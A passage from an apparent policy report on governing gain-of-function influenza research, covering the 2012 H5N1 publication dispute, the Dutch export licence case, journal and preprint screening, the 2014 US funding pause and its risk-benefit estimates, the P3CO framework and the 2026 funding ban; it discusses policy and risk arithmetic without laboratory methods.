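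WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the 22 technical experts there included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them. The group preferred publishing the papers in full later to publishing parts of them soon, and it extended the moratorium. A panel with so many influenza specialists was likely to value the research highly. But WHO also had a diplomatic reason to dislike secrecy. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that share influenza virus samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped sending samples if Americans withheld the results.

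NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It had new data on how the virus was evolving in the field, clarifications from the researchers and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The majority thought that nobody could readily misuse the information, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The minority concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain it came from.

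The government accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The moratorium continued until 23 January 2013, when the original signatories and one more researcher declared it over. They said its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

### The benefits and the critics' answers

On 30 December 2011, ten days after the request for redaction, three senior NIH scientists defended the research in the *Washington Post*. They were Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that had paid for it, his colleague Gary Nabel and NIH's director, Francis Collins. In *A flu virus risk worth taking* (Fauci, Nabel and Collins, 2011) they wrote that "much good can come from generating a potentially dangerous virus in the laboratory". But they expected that only people with an established need would see the details.

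Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would improve surveillance. If health officials knew which genetic changes to look for, they could recognize a threatening strain sooner, and even a few months' warning would give them time to slow or stop an outbreak. Each of the changes that Fouchier's group had identified had already turned up in natural H5N1 viruses, though not all together, which gave the argument some support. The six dissenters on NSABB replied that existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread, and that natural viruses might evolve along a different route, so officials who concentrated on the published mutations might overlook the ones that mattered. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for particular mutations. The board's majority was more hopeful because of the new field data, but those data were not public,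 so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

The three officials also expected help with vaccines and drugs. Manufacturers could begin work on a vaccine before an outbreak, and researchers could look for weak points in the virus that new drugs might target. The dissenters doubted that anyone would see the full benefit soon. Fauci and his co-authors partly conceded this when they wrote that a dangerous strain could arise in ways that laboratory studies had not predicted. A vaccine prepared for the laboratory virus might then match it poorly. Casadevall and Shenk, who introduced a series of articles on the moratorium in the journal *mBio* in 2012, asked for a clearer scientific rationale for such experiments. They suggested that researchers could develop safer systems that would provide comparable information.

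The remaining benefit was showing that the risk was real. Before these experiments, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could become airborne among mammals, and a government deciding how much vaccine to stockpile would want to know. Critics could object that ferrets are not people, but even if the ferret results are a valid warning, the redacted papers would have given it too. This benefit therefore supports doing the experiments much more strongly than it supports publishing the methods.

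*The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and colleagues, 2012), a set of comments in *Nature*, includes objections from several critics. D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, thought that an H5N1 virus that spread like pandemic flu would be the ultimate biological weapon and that nobody should publish a blueprint for it. Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester were more worried about an accidental escape, and made an early attempt to estimate its probability. Redaction could not affect the viruses already in Rotterdam and Madison, but it could limit how many other laboratories made them. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member, said that the board was concerned about more laboratories making the viruses in a December 2011 radio discussion, *Biomedical experiments and public safety* (The Diane Rehm Show, 2011). He mentioned both people with bad intentions and someone who merely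 wanted to work with the virus and had an accident.

Fauci's position shifted during 2012. In December 2011 he and his co-authors had described scientists, editors and funders working together to keep the information safe. In Fauci (2012), *Research on Highly Pathogenic H5N1 Influenza Virus*, he wanted the moratorium to continue until there were answers about why anyone should do these experiments and how to report them. He added that the general public had to help discuss the risks and understand them, and that all decisions had to be transparent. This was a considerable concession from the head of the institute that funded the work, because it meant that scientists' own confidence in the benefits was not enough and they had to win public consent. It is doubtful how far they did so. In December 2012 NIH held a workshop to get comments on draft funding rules from influenza researchers from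 several countries, and the following month the researchers ended the moratorium themselves.

### Why redaction failed

The board's first recommendation depended on giving the sensitive details only to vetted users, an approach now called managed access. NIH had promised to set up a secure system for this. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) recounts that the journals made their cooperation conditional on it. When the board met in March, the government still had no such system.

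The proposals that experts made at the time show why. John Steinbruner, an arms-control scholar, wanted an international committee to approve readers, show them the papers only on a screen and keep a record of who had seen what. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, proposed giving the genetic details to the heads of public-health laboratories in WHO's network after they signed a confidentiality agreement. Steinbruner expected his full system to take some time, because every country would have to accept the committee's authority. Gottron and Shea list other unsolved problems, such as who would hold the information, who would judge future applicants, and what would happen to a reader who passed it on or published work based on it.

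Few people had foreseen that export law would make this harder. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls as long as researchers share it openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied. The groups then needed licences to show their work to colleagues abroad, although many of the health officials who most needed it worked in Asia. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that foreign experts at the March meeting could read the manuscripts only on paper, under special licences, and had to hand the copies back.

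If a government agency had kept the details, anyone could have requested them under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would have had to release them unless an exemption applied. The government could have classified the papers, but then most of the foreign scientists it wanted to have access could not have read them.

The results had also begun to spread, and an official who later decides that a result is sensitive cannot find everyone who has heard it. Fouchier had described his results to the audience in Malta before the board saw them, and the journals had sent both manuscripts to reviewers.

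Some virologists also opposed managed access in principle. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes Vincent Racaniello's argument that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem. A committee that approved only established influenza researchers would exclude them. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus objected that the whole field seemed to be following the advice of one country, while most of the people at risk lived elsewhere.

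Michael Imperiale, another member of the board, told NPR that officials had said legal and security obstacles prevented sharing the papers with only some people. That seemed to leave the board a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which NPR's reporter called a big reason for its reversal. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to suppression, would have voted for redaction in the autumn and full publication in March without changing any opinion about the virus. The clarifications about Fouchier's virus probably reassured some members, but the March vote is weak evidence that the first one was mistaken. The board continued to say that the government urgently needed a system of controlled access for future papers.

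### The Dutch export licence

Some Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper altogether but had no law that allowed it, so they turned to the European Union's export controls, which are meant to prevent the spread of weapons. The government required him to get an export licence before he submitted the revised manuscript to *Science*. Once an American journal had the paper, the US constitution would protect the journal's right to publish it, and the Dutch government could not stop it.

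Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, which risked up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway because it objected to the licence requirement in principle.

The argument depended on whether Fouchier's work qualified for the exemption for basic research. Fouchier said it did. But Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, pointed out to Arms Control Law that Fouchier had at other times described the same work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions were probably sincere, but an exemption for basic research gives scientists a reason to emphasize curiosity in court and usefulness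 in grant applications.

In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in summer 2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had the right to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen thought Dutch scientists would continue to apply for licences in similar cases, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying.

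The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had meanwhile proposed an independent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. This left the country with a procedure that applies mainly when a scientist is ready to send results abroad.

### Review before and after the work

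By the time someone submits a paper, the organism exists, the staff know how to make it, and an accident is already possible. A reviewer can affect only how far the information spreads. NSABB similarly said in March 2012 that funders and institutions should identify such issues early, not when a manuscript is ready for publication.

They had plenty of chances to do so here. NIH had chosen to fund the work, and Erasmus had upgraded its laboratory for it. Fouchier sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct and, according to van der Bruggen, used it when he started the project. Yet Gottron and Shea report that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their papers. The earlier reviews had mainly considered whether the laboratories could contain the virus, and nobody accused either group of breaking a rule.

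The case for reviewing papers is that independent scientists often first see the work at publication. NSABB's members credited the journals and their peer reviewers, as well as the researchers and the government, with recognizing the problem. The peer reviewers had no part in planning the experiments and could see the actual results, which had surprised even Fouchier. But nobody raised a concern about misuse when the 2001 mousepox paper was peer reviewed. Reviewers can therefore catch what others have missed, but a funder would be unwise to rely on them.

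The US government did start screening research at an earlier stage. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the government's DURC policy of March 2012 would have covered the H5N1 experiments. When NIH first applied the policy, it found 785 projects that used a listed agent and classed ten of them as DURC, seven of which involved influenza. This suggests that early screening need not burden many researchers, although a count of projects already under way cannot account for unexpected results that come later.

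In February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended, HHS added stricter rules for experiments expected to make H5N1 airborne among mammals. Officials above NIH had to approve each project, and it had to meet seven criteria. For example, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question. Epstein considers the first of these the most important, because a laboratory that builds a virus that would never evolve naturally may create the only threat its research could help against. Researchers also had to be able to expect to share the results widely, which in effect meant that HHS should not fund a project whose results would need redaction.

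### How journals and preprint servers screen now

The two journals drew opposite conclusions from the dispute. *Nature* announced in May 2012 that it would no longer consider removing key details from a paper or restricting them to selected readers. The editor of *Science* favoured an international system for giving sensitive information to those who needed it. In a November 2012 draft, NSABB tried to define when such a system would be justified. It listed four conditions for H5N1 research: the work makes the virus more harmful or transmissible, could cause harm soon, concerns a strain against which existing countermeasures are inadequate, and gives someone nearly everything needed to misuse it. NSABB did not settle whether a paper had to meet all four, and it acknowledged that each requires judgement.

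Since 2003 many journals have voluntarily screened submissions for potential misuse, each in its own way. Between 2017 and 2019 several journals tried out a reporting checklist that gave authors a free-text box to disclose any dual-use oversight. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the checklist for leaving the reporting to authors and not asking how anyone had assessed the risks. Authors can also avoid journal review by posting their work publicly on a preprint server. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions, but Sharma and colleagues describe this screening as quick and less thorough than a journal's assessment.

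To find out what such servers let through, Sharma and colleagues collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms reduced these to 2,361. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 signs of dual-use content. The model scored every abstract three times, and the researchers flagged a preprint if its average reached 3 on any sign.

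They flagged 232 preprints, or 23.2% of the sample. Of these, 114 met at least one of the nine criteria for dual-use research of concern, 142 met at least one of the three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and 53 met the threshold for technical detail, such as precise doses or production methods, that might help someone misuse the research. Thirteen preprints belonged to all three groups.

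The 23.2% applies to preprints that the keyword search had already picked out. If the rate held for all 2,361, about 550 preprints would be flagged, or roughly 1% of the whole collection. That count would include abstracts that merely resemble risky research. The model's instructions include an example that gives high scores to a study comparing H5N1 strains from people, cattle and mountain lions, though the study didn't make any of them more dangerous. Under the official definition of DURC, a reviewer would also have to ask whether someone could directly misapply the results.

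The scores also depended heavily on the model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same preprints an average of 0.19 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 scored the same abstract again, it was consistent enough for even tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria, and human experts did not check the scores on a large scale. The scoring did separate relevant from irrelevant work, since random preprints from outside the keyword selection scored close to zero. This makes the method plausible for choosing which papers an expert should read first, but not for deciding which ones to block. The study also couldn't show how well bioRxiv's screening works, because it did not include the submissions bioRxiv had rejected, and it left out the full texts, where most of the usable detail would be.

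Sharma and colleagues propose that authors declare dual-use content on a form when they post a preprint, and that biosafety committees use automated scores to set priorities. They also suggest that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to authenticated researchers, which is close to what NSABB asked for in 2011. Some databases of human genetic data already have a tested way to vet readers, but they restrict access to protect donors' privacy. A journal that restricted access to virus research would still have to deal with the export rules that Fouchier and Kawaoka faced.

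## The 2014 US funding pause: weighing risks against benefits

In 2012 scientists and governments argued mainly about whether to publish the bird flu experiments, but by 2014 they were arguing about whether the US government should fund such work at all. On 17 October 2014 the government paused new funding for research likely to make certain respiratory viruses more dangerous, until it had weighed the risks against the benefits. It expected to finish in less than a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017, when there was still no agreed estimate of either the risks or the benefits.

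### What the pause covered

In the summer of 2014, several federal laboratories admitted mistakes with dangerous pathogens. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had moved anthrax bacteria out of high containment, wrongly believing they were harmless. The CDC had also shipped an influenza sample without realizing that it contained H5N1. On the NIH campus, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), by a working group of the federal biosecurity board (NSABB), acknowledged that none of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments. But defenders of the experiments had relied on the competence of leading laboratories, and the incidents made that competence harder to take on trust.

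Influenza researchers had resumed work after their own moratorium. In 2014 Kawaoka's group described a synthetic virus resembling the 1918 strain, and another group reported that an altered bird flu virus of a different type could spread through the air between ferrets.

The pause applied to influenza viruses and to the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Under HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), agencies would not fund new projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Researchers could still study natural strains unless they expected their tests to have the same effect. In answers to common questions that November, HHS also exempted computer models, most surveillance, and experiments with isolated genes that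 produced no infectious virus. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

The announcement surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Agencies stopped ongoing work funded by contract but could only ask grant holders to stop voluntarily. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, counted more than 250 active NIH projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles, so the pause affected at most about 7% of them. Around the end of 2014, officials let a few of the influenza and MERS studies resume, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

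### Two groups of scientists

Scientists had organized on both sides before the pause began. The Cambridge Working Group, named after the Massachusetts city where it met in July 2014, wanted researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. The group, whose founders included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, pointed to that summer's incidents and the frequency of accidents in American laboratories. *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs” (2019)* cites federal figures showing 749 incidents from 2009 to 2015 at laboratories that work with regulated pathogens, or about two a week. Few such incidents infect anyone, but a single infection with a virus that spreads easily could start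 an outbreak.

Scientists for Science formed later that month, and its signatories included Fouchier and Kawaoka. They were confident that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and argued that this work was necessary for medicine. Governments had already spent heavily on high-containment laboratories, training and regulation. The signatories thought that running these laboratories well was a better defence than limiting the types of experiment. They also warned that risks and benefits are difficult to compare accurately because research results are often unexpected and accumulate over time.

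Both groups wanted further discussion, so in practice they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. If benefits are harder to predict than accidents, making research wait for an assessment will tend to count all of the risks but only some of the benefits. But if research continues during the assessment, the public bears a risk that nobody has measured. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the possible consequences were serious enough to justify waiting, and they tried to show that the risk could be roughly measured.

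### Multiplying out the risk

One calculation of the risk begins with accidents at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second highest of four containment levels. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories that handled regulated pathogens reported four infections at this level over about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

In a simulation of an escaped influenza virus, one infected worker had a 10 to 20% chance of starting an outbreak that could not be contained. Simpler models gave a range from about 5 to 60%. Multiplying this wider range by the 0.2% chance per laboratory-year that a worker is infected gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year that the work causes a pandemic.

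Past influenza pandemics infected about 24 to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new pandemic would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper limit is close to the death rate among people with confirmed H5N1 infections, and the lower one represents a much weaker virus. With the world's population at about 7 billion in 2014, such a pandemic would kill between about 17 million (7 billion × 0.24 × 0.01) and 1.6 billion people (7 billion × 0.38 × 0.60).

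Combining the low figures gives about 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and combining the high ones gives about 1.6 million. The original article put the upper limit at 1.4 million, a figure other writers have often repeated, but *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected the arithmetic. These are averages over extremely unequal outcomes. At the low end, a laboratory would cause one pandemic every 10,000 years on average, and in almost all of those years nobody outside the laboratory would die from its work.

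The fatality rate accounts for most of the range, because its upper limit is 60 times its lower one. The infection rate is less precise than it looks, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, for which the government had not published separate totals. The true rate at BSL-3 must therefore have been higher. NIH's infectious-disease laboratories recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged, however, that influenza laboratories often take more precautions than BSL-3 requires, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

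### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which estimated the risk for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He started from the same American reports but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had access to the pathogens over seven years, so he put the risk of infection below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced it for each of his laboratory's precautions and arrived at less than one infection per million years for a staff of ten. After further reductions for the chance of spread, he expected an infection to spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

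The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million at both their lower and upper limits. The table breaks this difference into its parts.

| Step | Fouchier's reduction | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting viral infections per person instead of all infections per laboratory | about 14 times | Infections and hours worked, by pathogen and biosafety level |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | Records of accidents and near misses, and studies of human error |
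| Vaccinating staff | about 3 times | Tests of the vaccine against the altered virus |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | How often staff notice an exposure, and tests of the drugs |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 times | Clinical studies of how infectious such patients are |
| Quarantine | 100 times | How soon laboratories detected past infections |
| Weaker spread than pandemic influenza | 2 times | Only indirect evidence, since nobody can ethically test it on people |

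The infection steps together account for a factor of about 2,000, and the steps after infection for 20,000. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every one of these steps. They pointed out that seeing no infections over a given number of laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below one divided by that number. The usual statistical rule sets the upper limit at three divided by that number. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had come from virus laboratories, the limit would be about 0.15%, only slightly below their own estimate of 0.2%.

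They also thought the factors for sealed cabinets and quarantine were arbitrary. They considered a factor of 5 to 8 more realistic than 100 for how much vaccines and drugs reduce the amount of virus a patient passes on. The accident data already reflected some of these precautions, because many of the workers in those records also had vaccines and prompt treatment.

The most serious problem is that several precautions can fail together. Quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if someone notices the exposure. If staff miss one exposure in ten, they can reduce the total risk by at most a factor of ten with these measures, however well the measures work the other nine times. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, so one in ten may be optimistic. The CDC's mistakes in 2014 also put people outside the original laboratory at risk, who might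 have been unvaccinated and had no reason to quarantine themselves.

Fouchier had a good argument that his laboratory shouldn't be compared with an average one. His staff worked with airtight equipment that most BSL-3 laboratories lack, and he reported no infections in a decade of such studies. But those ten years can't establish a rate of one infection in a million years. His estimate also covered only one well-equipped laboratory, while a funder has to consider others that may take up the same research. He partly accepted this, since he supported restarting the work only in laboratories with comparable precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that a model that gives such a tiny probability may itself be wrong, a problem physicists have also faced with particle colliders.

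The two sides also disagreed about how many people would die. Fouchier called the assumed infection and fatality rates unrealistic but offered no alternatives. He argued that doctors miss mild cases of H5N1, which would make the 60% fatality figure much too high. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence that many cases were missed. Well-designed blood surveys could settle the question for the natural virus, but not for an altered one. The probability matters far more than the death toll, because even with the worst toll of 1.6 billion, Fouchier's highest probability implies only about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

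### Why the benefits were harder to count

An accident leads to deaths by a fairly clear path, through an infection and then an outbreak, whereas a benefit depends on more people making more decisions. A laboratory finding might help health officials prepare for a dangerous strain, but only if someone samples the right animal, recognizes the warning and persuades a government to pay for a vaccine in time. Nobody had data on how often this would happen.

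Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends heavily on which risk estimate is right. Fouchier noted that a natural influenza pandemic had occurred about every 30 years over the last century. If the average one kills ten million people, the toll is about 330,000 a year. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a laboratory's research would have to cut this toll by 0.6% to prevent as many deaths as it was expected to cause. At the high end, the expected deaths from the research would exceed the whole natural toll, so even preventing every natural pandemic death would not offset them. If Fouchier was right about the probability, almost any benefit would be enough.

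The benefit also has to exceed what the same money could achieve elsewhere. Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed comparing two sets of influenza projects with the same budget, one that includes the risky experiments and one that replaces them with other research, vaccines or surveillance. This is a good answer to the argument from unexpected discoveries, since safer research can also produce them. The answer is less persuasive if an experiment explores something no other project would, but then its supporters should be able to say what that is.

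Both sides tended to describe the viruses differently depending on whether they were discussing risks or benefits. Fouchier had called his altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but later argued that adapting it to ferrets had probably made it less suited to people. Critics doubted that ferret results could help predict human pandemics, yet cited the same results as a reason to fear one. Imperiale and Casadevall had pointed out that doubts about the ferret results apply to the risks as much as to the benefits.

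Lipsitch and Inglesby replied with a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are also dangerous to people. The risk of the experiments would then fall by a factor of four, which would still leave it very high on their estimate. But officials who used the results to choose which natural viruses to worry about would choose wrongly three times out of four, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought this might cancel or even reverse the benefit. That goes too far, because a warning that is right one time in four can be very useful if false alarms do little harm. Their evidence from the 2009 influenza pandemic is stronger. The virus that caused it lacked a mutation that experts treated as a warning sign, so a search for that mutation would have directed attention to other viruses.

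### Could a safer experiment answer the question?

One way to avoid putting a number on the benefits is to ask whether researchers could get them with less risk. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took this test from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the trials of Nazi doctors. The code allows experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits are large enough and safer methods cannot achieve them. It was written for research on human subjects, but a pandemic would endanger people who had not even agreed to take part.

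Researchers can use safer methods, such as computer models, separate pieces of a virus, weakened strains, or strains engineered so that they cannot easily spread outside the laboratory. Whether these are good enough depends on the goal. As Casadevall and colleagues argued, the only way to be certain whether H5N1 can become airborne among mammals is to make a virus that does. But there are many other ways to reduce deaths in the next pandemic, including better vaccines that work against several strains.

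A researcher can nearly always state a question so narrowly that only the preferred experiment would answer it. Reviewers therefore also have to ask why anyone needs that answer. This is awkward for curiosity-driven work, which may have no purpose beyond answering the narrow question.

### The Gryphon assessment

According to CIDRAP, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to compare the risks and benefits, and the firm delivered a 1,001-page report. Its principal investigator presented the findings to NSABB in January 2016 in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). Like Lipsitch and Inglesby, Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection, the chance that an outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it does. But it estimated how much each modification changes the risk compared with research on the natural virus,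 rather than how many people the research might kill.

Gryphon had wanted to estimate the absolute risk but could not. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error was the main source of risk, but they found only one set of measurements of it from biological laboratories, on animal bites. They had to borrow other error rates from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Comparing a modified virus with a natural one avoids part of this problem. If workers spill both equally often, dividing one risk estimate by the other cancels out the unknown spill rate.

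The assessment found that even with the most contagious influenza viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Some modifications greatly increased the risk, while others made no difference. Most altered viruses would be less dangerous than the worst natural pandemic strain, but a few could be more dangerous.

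Gryphon also considered deliberate acts. Someone who stole a virus or an infected animal and secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker under medical supervision. Such an act would need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents, so Casagrande recommended giving biosecurity as much attention as biosafety. For influenza, publishing the results would add little risk because researchers had already published the relevant methods.

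To assess the benefits, the team collected arguments from both sides, contacted the people who had made them and interviewed researchers. It had too little data to estimate lives saved, but it found that some of the work had benefits that other methods could not provide. For example, certain coronavirus studies were critical for developing laboratory animals that become ill in the same way as people, which researchers need for testing vaccines and drugs. In other cases, safer methods could supply much of the same information.

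These findings were not enough for the government to decide which projects to fund. In one worked example, a modification made an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape and the resulting death toll ten times as high, so the risk was 20 to 30 times as high. Casagrande told the National Academies in February 2016 that such a number was hard to interpret without an agreed level of acceptable risk. A large increase from a very low level may be harmless, and a laboratory next door may already be studying a natural virus that poses more risk. The comparison also depended on which natural strain was used as the benchmark. Between January and February, Gryphon took more account of people's existing immunity, and a different strain became the most dangerous.

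The missing data would not have been very expensive to collect. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year on safety research and a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, modeled on aviation's. In 1974 a passenger jet crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident but warned only its own pilots. The government then set up a reporting system that does not penalize people who admit mistakes. NSABB recommended a similar system for laboratories, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not adopt it.

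### Selgelid's ethical analysis

NIH also commissioned the bioethicist Michael Selgelid to consider how to make decisions with such incomplete evidence. In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), he argued that even perfect figures would not settle the matter, because people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh different kinds of gain and loss. In particular, they disagree about whether scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake or only for what it helps people do. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake may accept the risk of an experiment that has no likely medical use.

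Selgelid proposed judging research by eight considerations: the importance of the question, the balance of benefits and risks, the effort to minimize risks, how manageable those risks are, justice, democratic decision-making, the quality of the evidence and international involvement. Justice, democratic decision-making and international involvement cover concerns that an estimate of expected deaths leaves out. A pandemic would harm people in countries that could not afford vaccines developed from the research, so adding up worldwide gains and losses could hide an unfair distribution. The public also has a claim to decide how much risk it will accept, and people outside the country that funds the research have a stake in the decision.

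Selgelid treated all eight principles as matters of degree, so a study could be weaker on one and stronger on another. This is closer than a checklist to how people make difficult choices. But it sets no firm limit, so an important enough question might excuse almost any risk. In its May 2016 draft, NSABB's working group was firmer. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks.

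### The P3CO framework and its record

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review framework called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* sets out the framework's main definitions. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. An *enhanced* one results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

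A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review at NIH or another HHS agency. If the agency reasonably anticipated that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it referred the project to HHS. A group of government experts in fields such as science, security, public health, law and ethics then advised the agency, which made the final decision. The group considered whether:

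1. independent experts had found the research scientifically sound;
2. the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
3. the potential benefits justified the risks;
4. no equally effective and safer method could answer the same question;
5. the researchers and their institution could work safely and respond quickly to an accident;
6. they were likely to communicate the results responsibly;
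7. the type of funding allowed continued oversight;
8. the research was ethically justifiable.

The fourth criterion repeated a test that HHS had applied to H5N1 experiments since 2013. The third was much harder to apply, because Gryphon had been unable to give a total for either the risks or the benefits.

HHS had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. In 2018 it approved two of them, which let bird flu work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories continue. It did not announce these decisions, and the public learned of them in February 2019 from a news report in *Science*. HHS did not publish the reviews or the reviewers' names, and said the reviews contained confidential information from grant applications. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended that the government publish each review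 before the work began and require approval from senior officials.

Perhaps only three projects met the definition. Some researchers may also have redesigned their experiments to avoid review, which would count as a success. Or agency staff may have referred too few projects. Outsiders could not tell these explanations apart, because HHS did not publish a list of the projects that agencies considered but decided not to refer.

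### Who decided, and what they could anticipate

The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for a second review, which took place in the same department. By then the agency's reviewers had already judged the science worthwhile, and a referral meant delay and possible embarrassment. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued in 2014 that people with no personal stake should direct the assessment of risks. Agency staff understand the experiments best and can ask for a safer design before they award any money. This is a good reason to let them advise, but a weaker reason to let them decide which projects anyone else sees. NSABB's working group had recommended an external advisory body, open to the public, to help evaluate the policy over time. It also wanted oversight of privately funded research, which P3CO did not cover.

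The words "reasonably anticipated" also caused a problem because they required researchers to predict the result of an experiment they were doing to learn that result. A researcher who sets out to make a virus airborne can hardly deny expecting it, but one who changes a virus to see what happens may honestly expect nothing dangerous. Exploratory work is therefore more likely to escape review, though even a small chance of a dangerous result can matter. If an experiment has a 5% chance of creating the sort of virus that Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind, even their low estimate implies about 100 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Disagreement over what researchers should have anticipated became much more bitter during the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

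There was nevertheless a good case for keeping the scope narrow. The pause covered any expected increase in harm to mammals, so it affected studies that made coronaviruses cause disease in laboratory animals. Gryphon later found these studies critical for developing vaccines and drugs. P3CO avoided some of this disruption by requiring a likely danger to people and by excluding surveillance and vaccine production. A broader rule would have delayed more of this research, and reviewers with hundreds of cases would have had less time for the few dangerous ones. Also requiring researchers to stop and report any unexpected increase in danger would catch many of the surprises with a smaller burden, though only after the virus exists.

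## The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

Under P3CO, HHS could fund work on an enhanced pandemic pathogen if the benefits seemed to justify the risks. In July 2026 the US government ruled out such funding for what it now calls *dangerous gain-of-function* (DGOF) research, and it plans to send borderline projects to an independent board. Investigators, many of whom have never dealt with security rules before, make the initial decision about which projects are dangerous and which are borderline.

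### The dispute over COVID-19's origin

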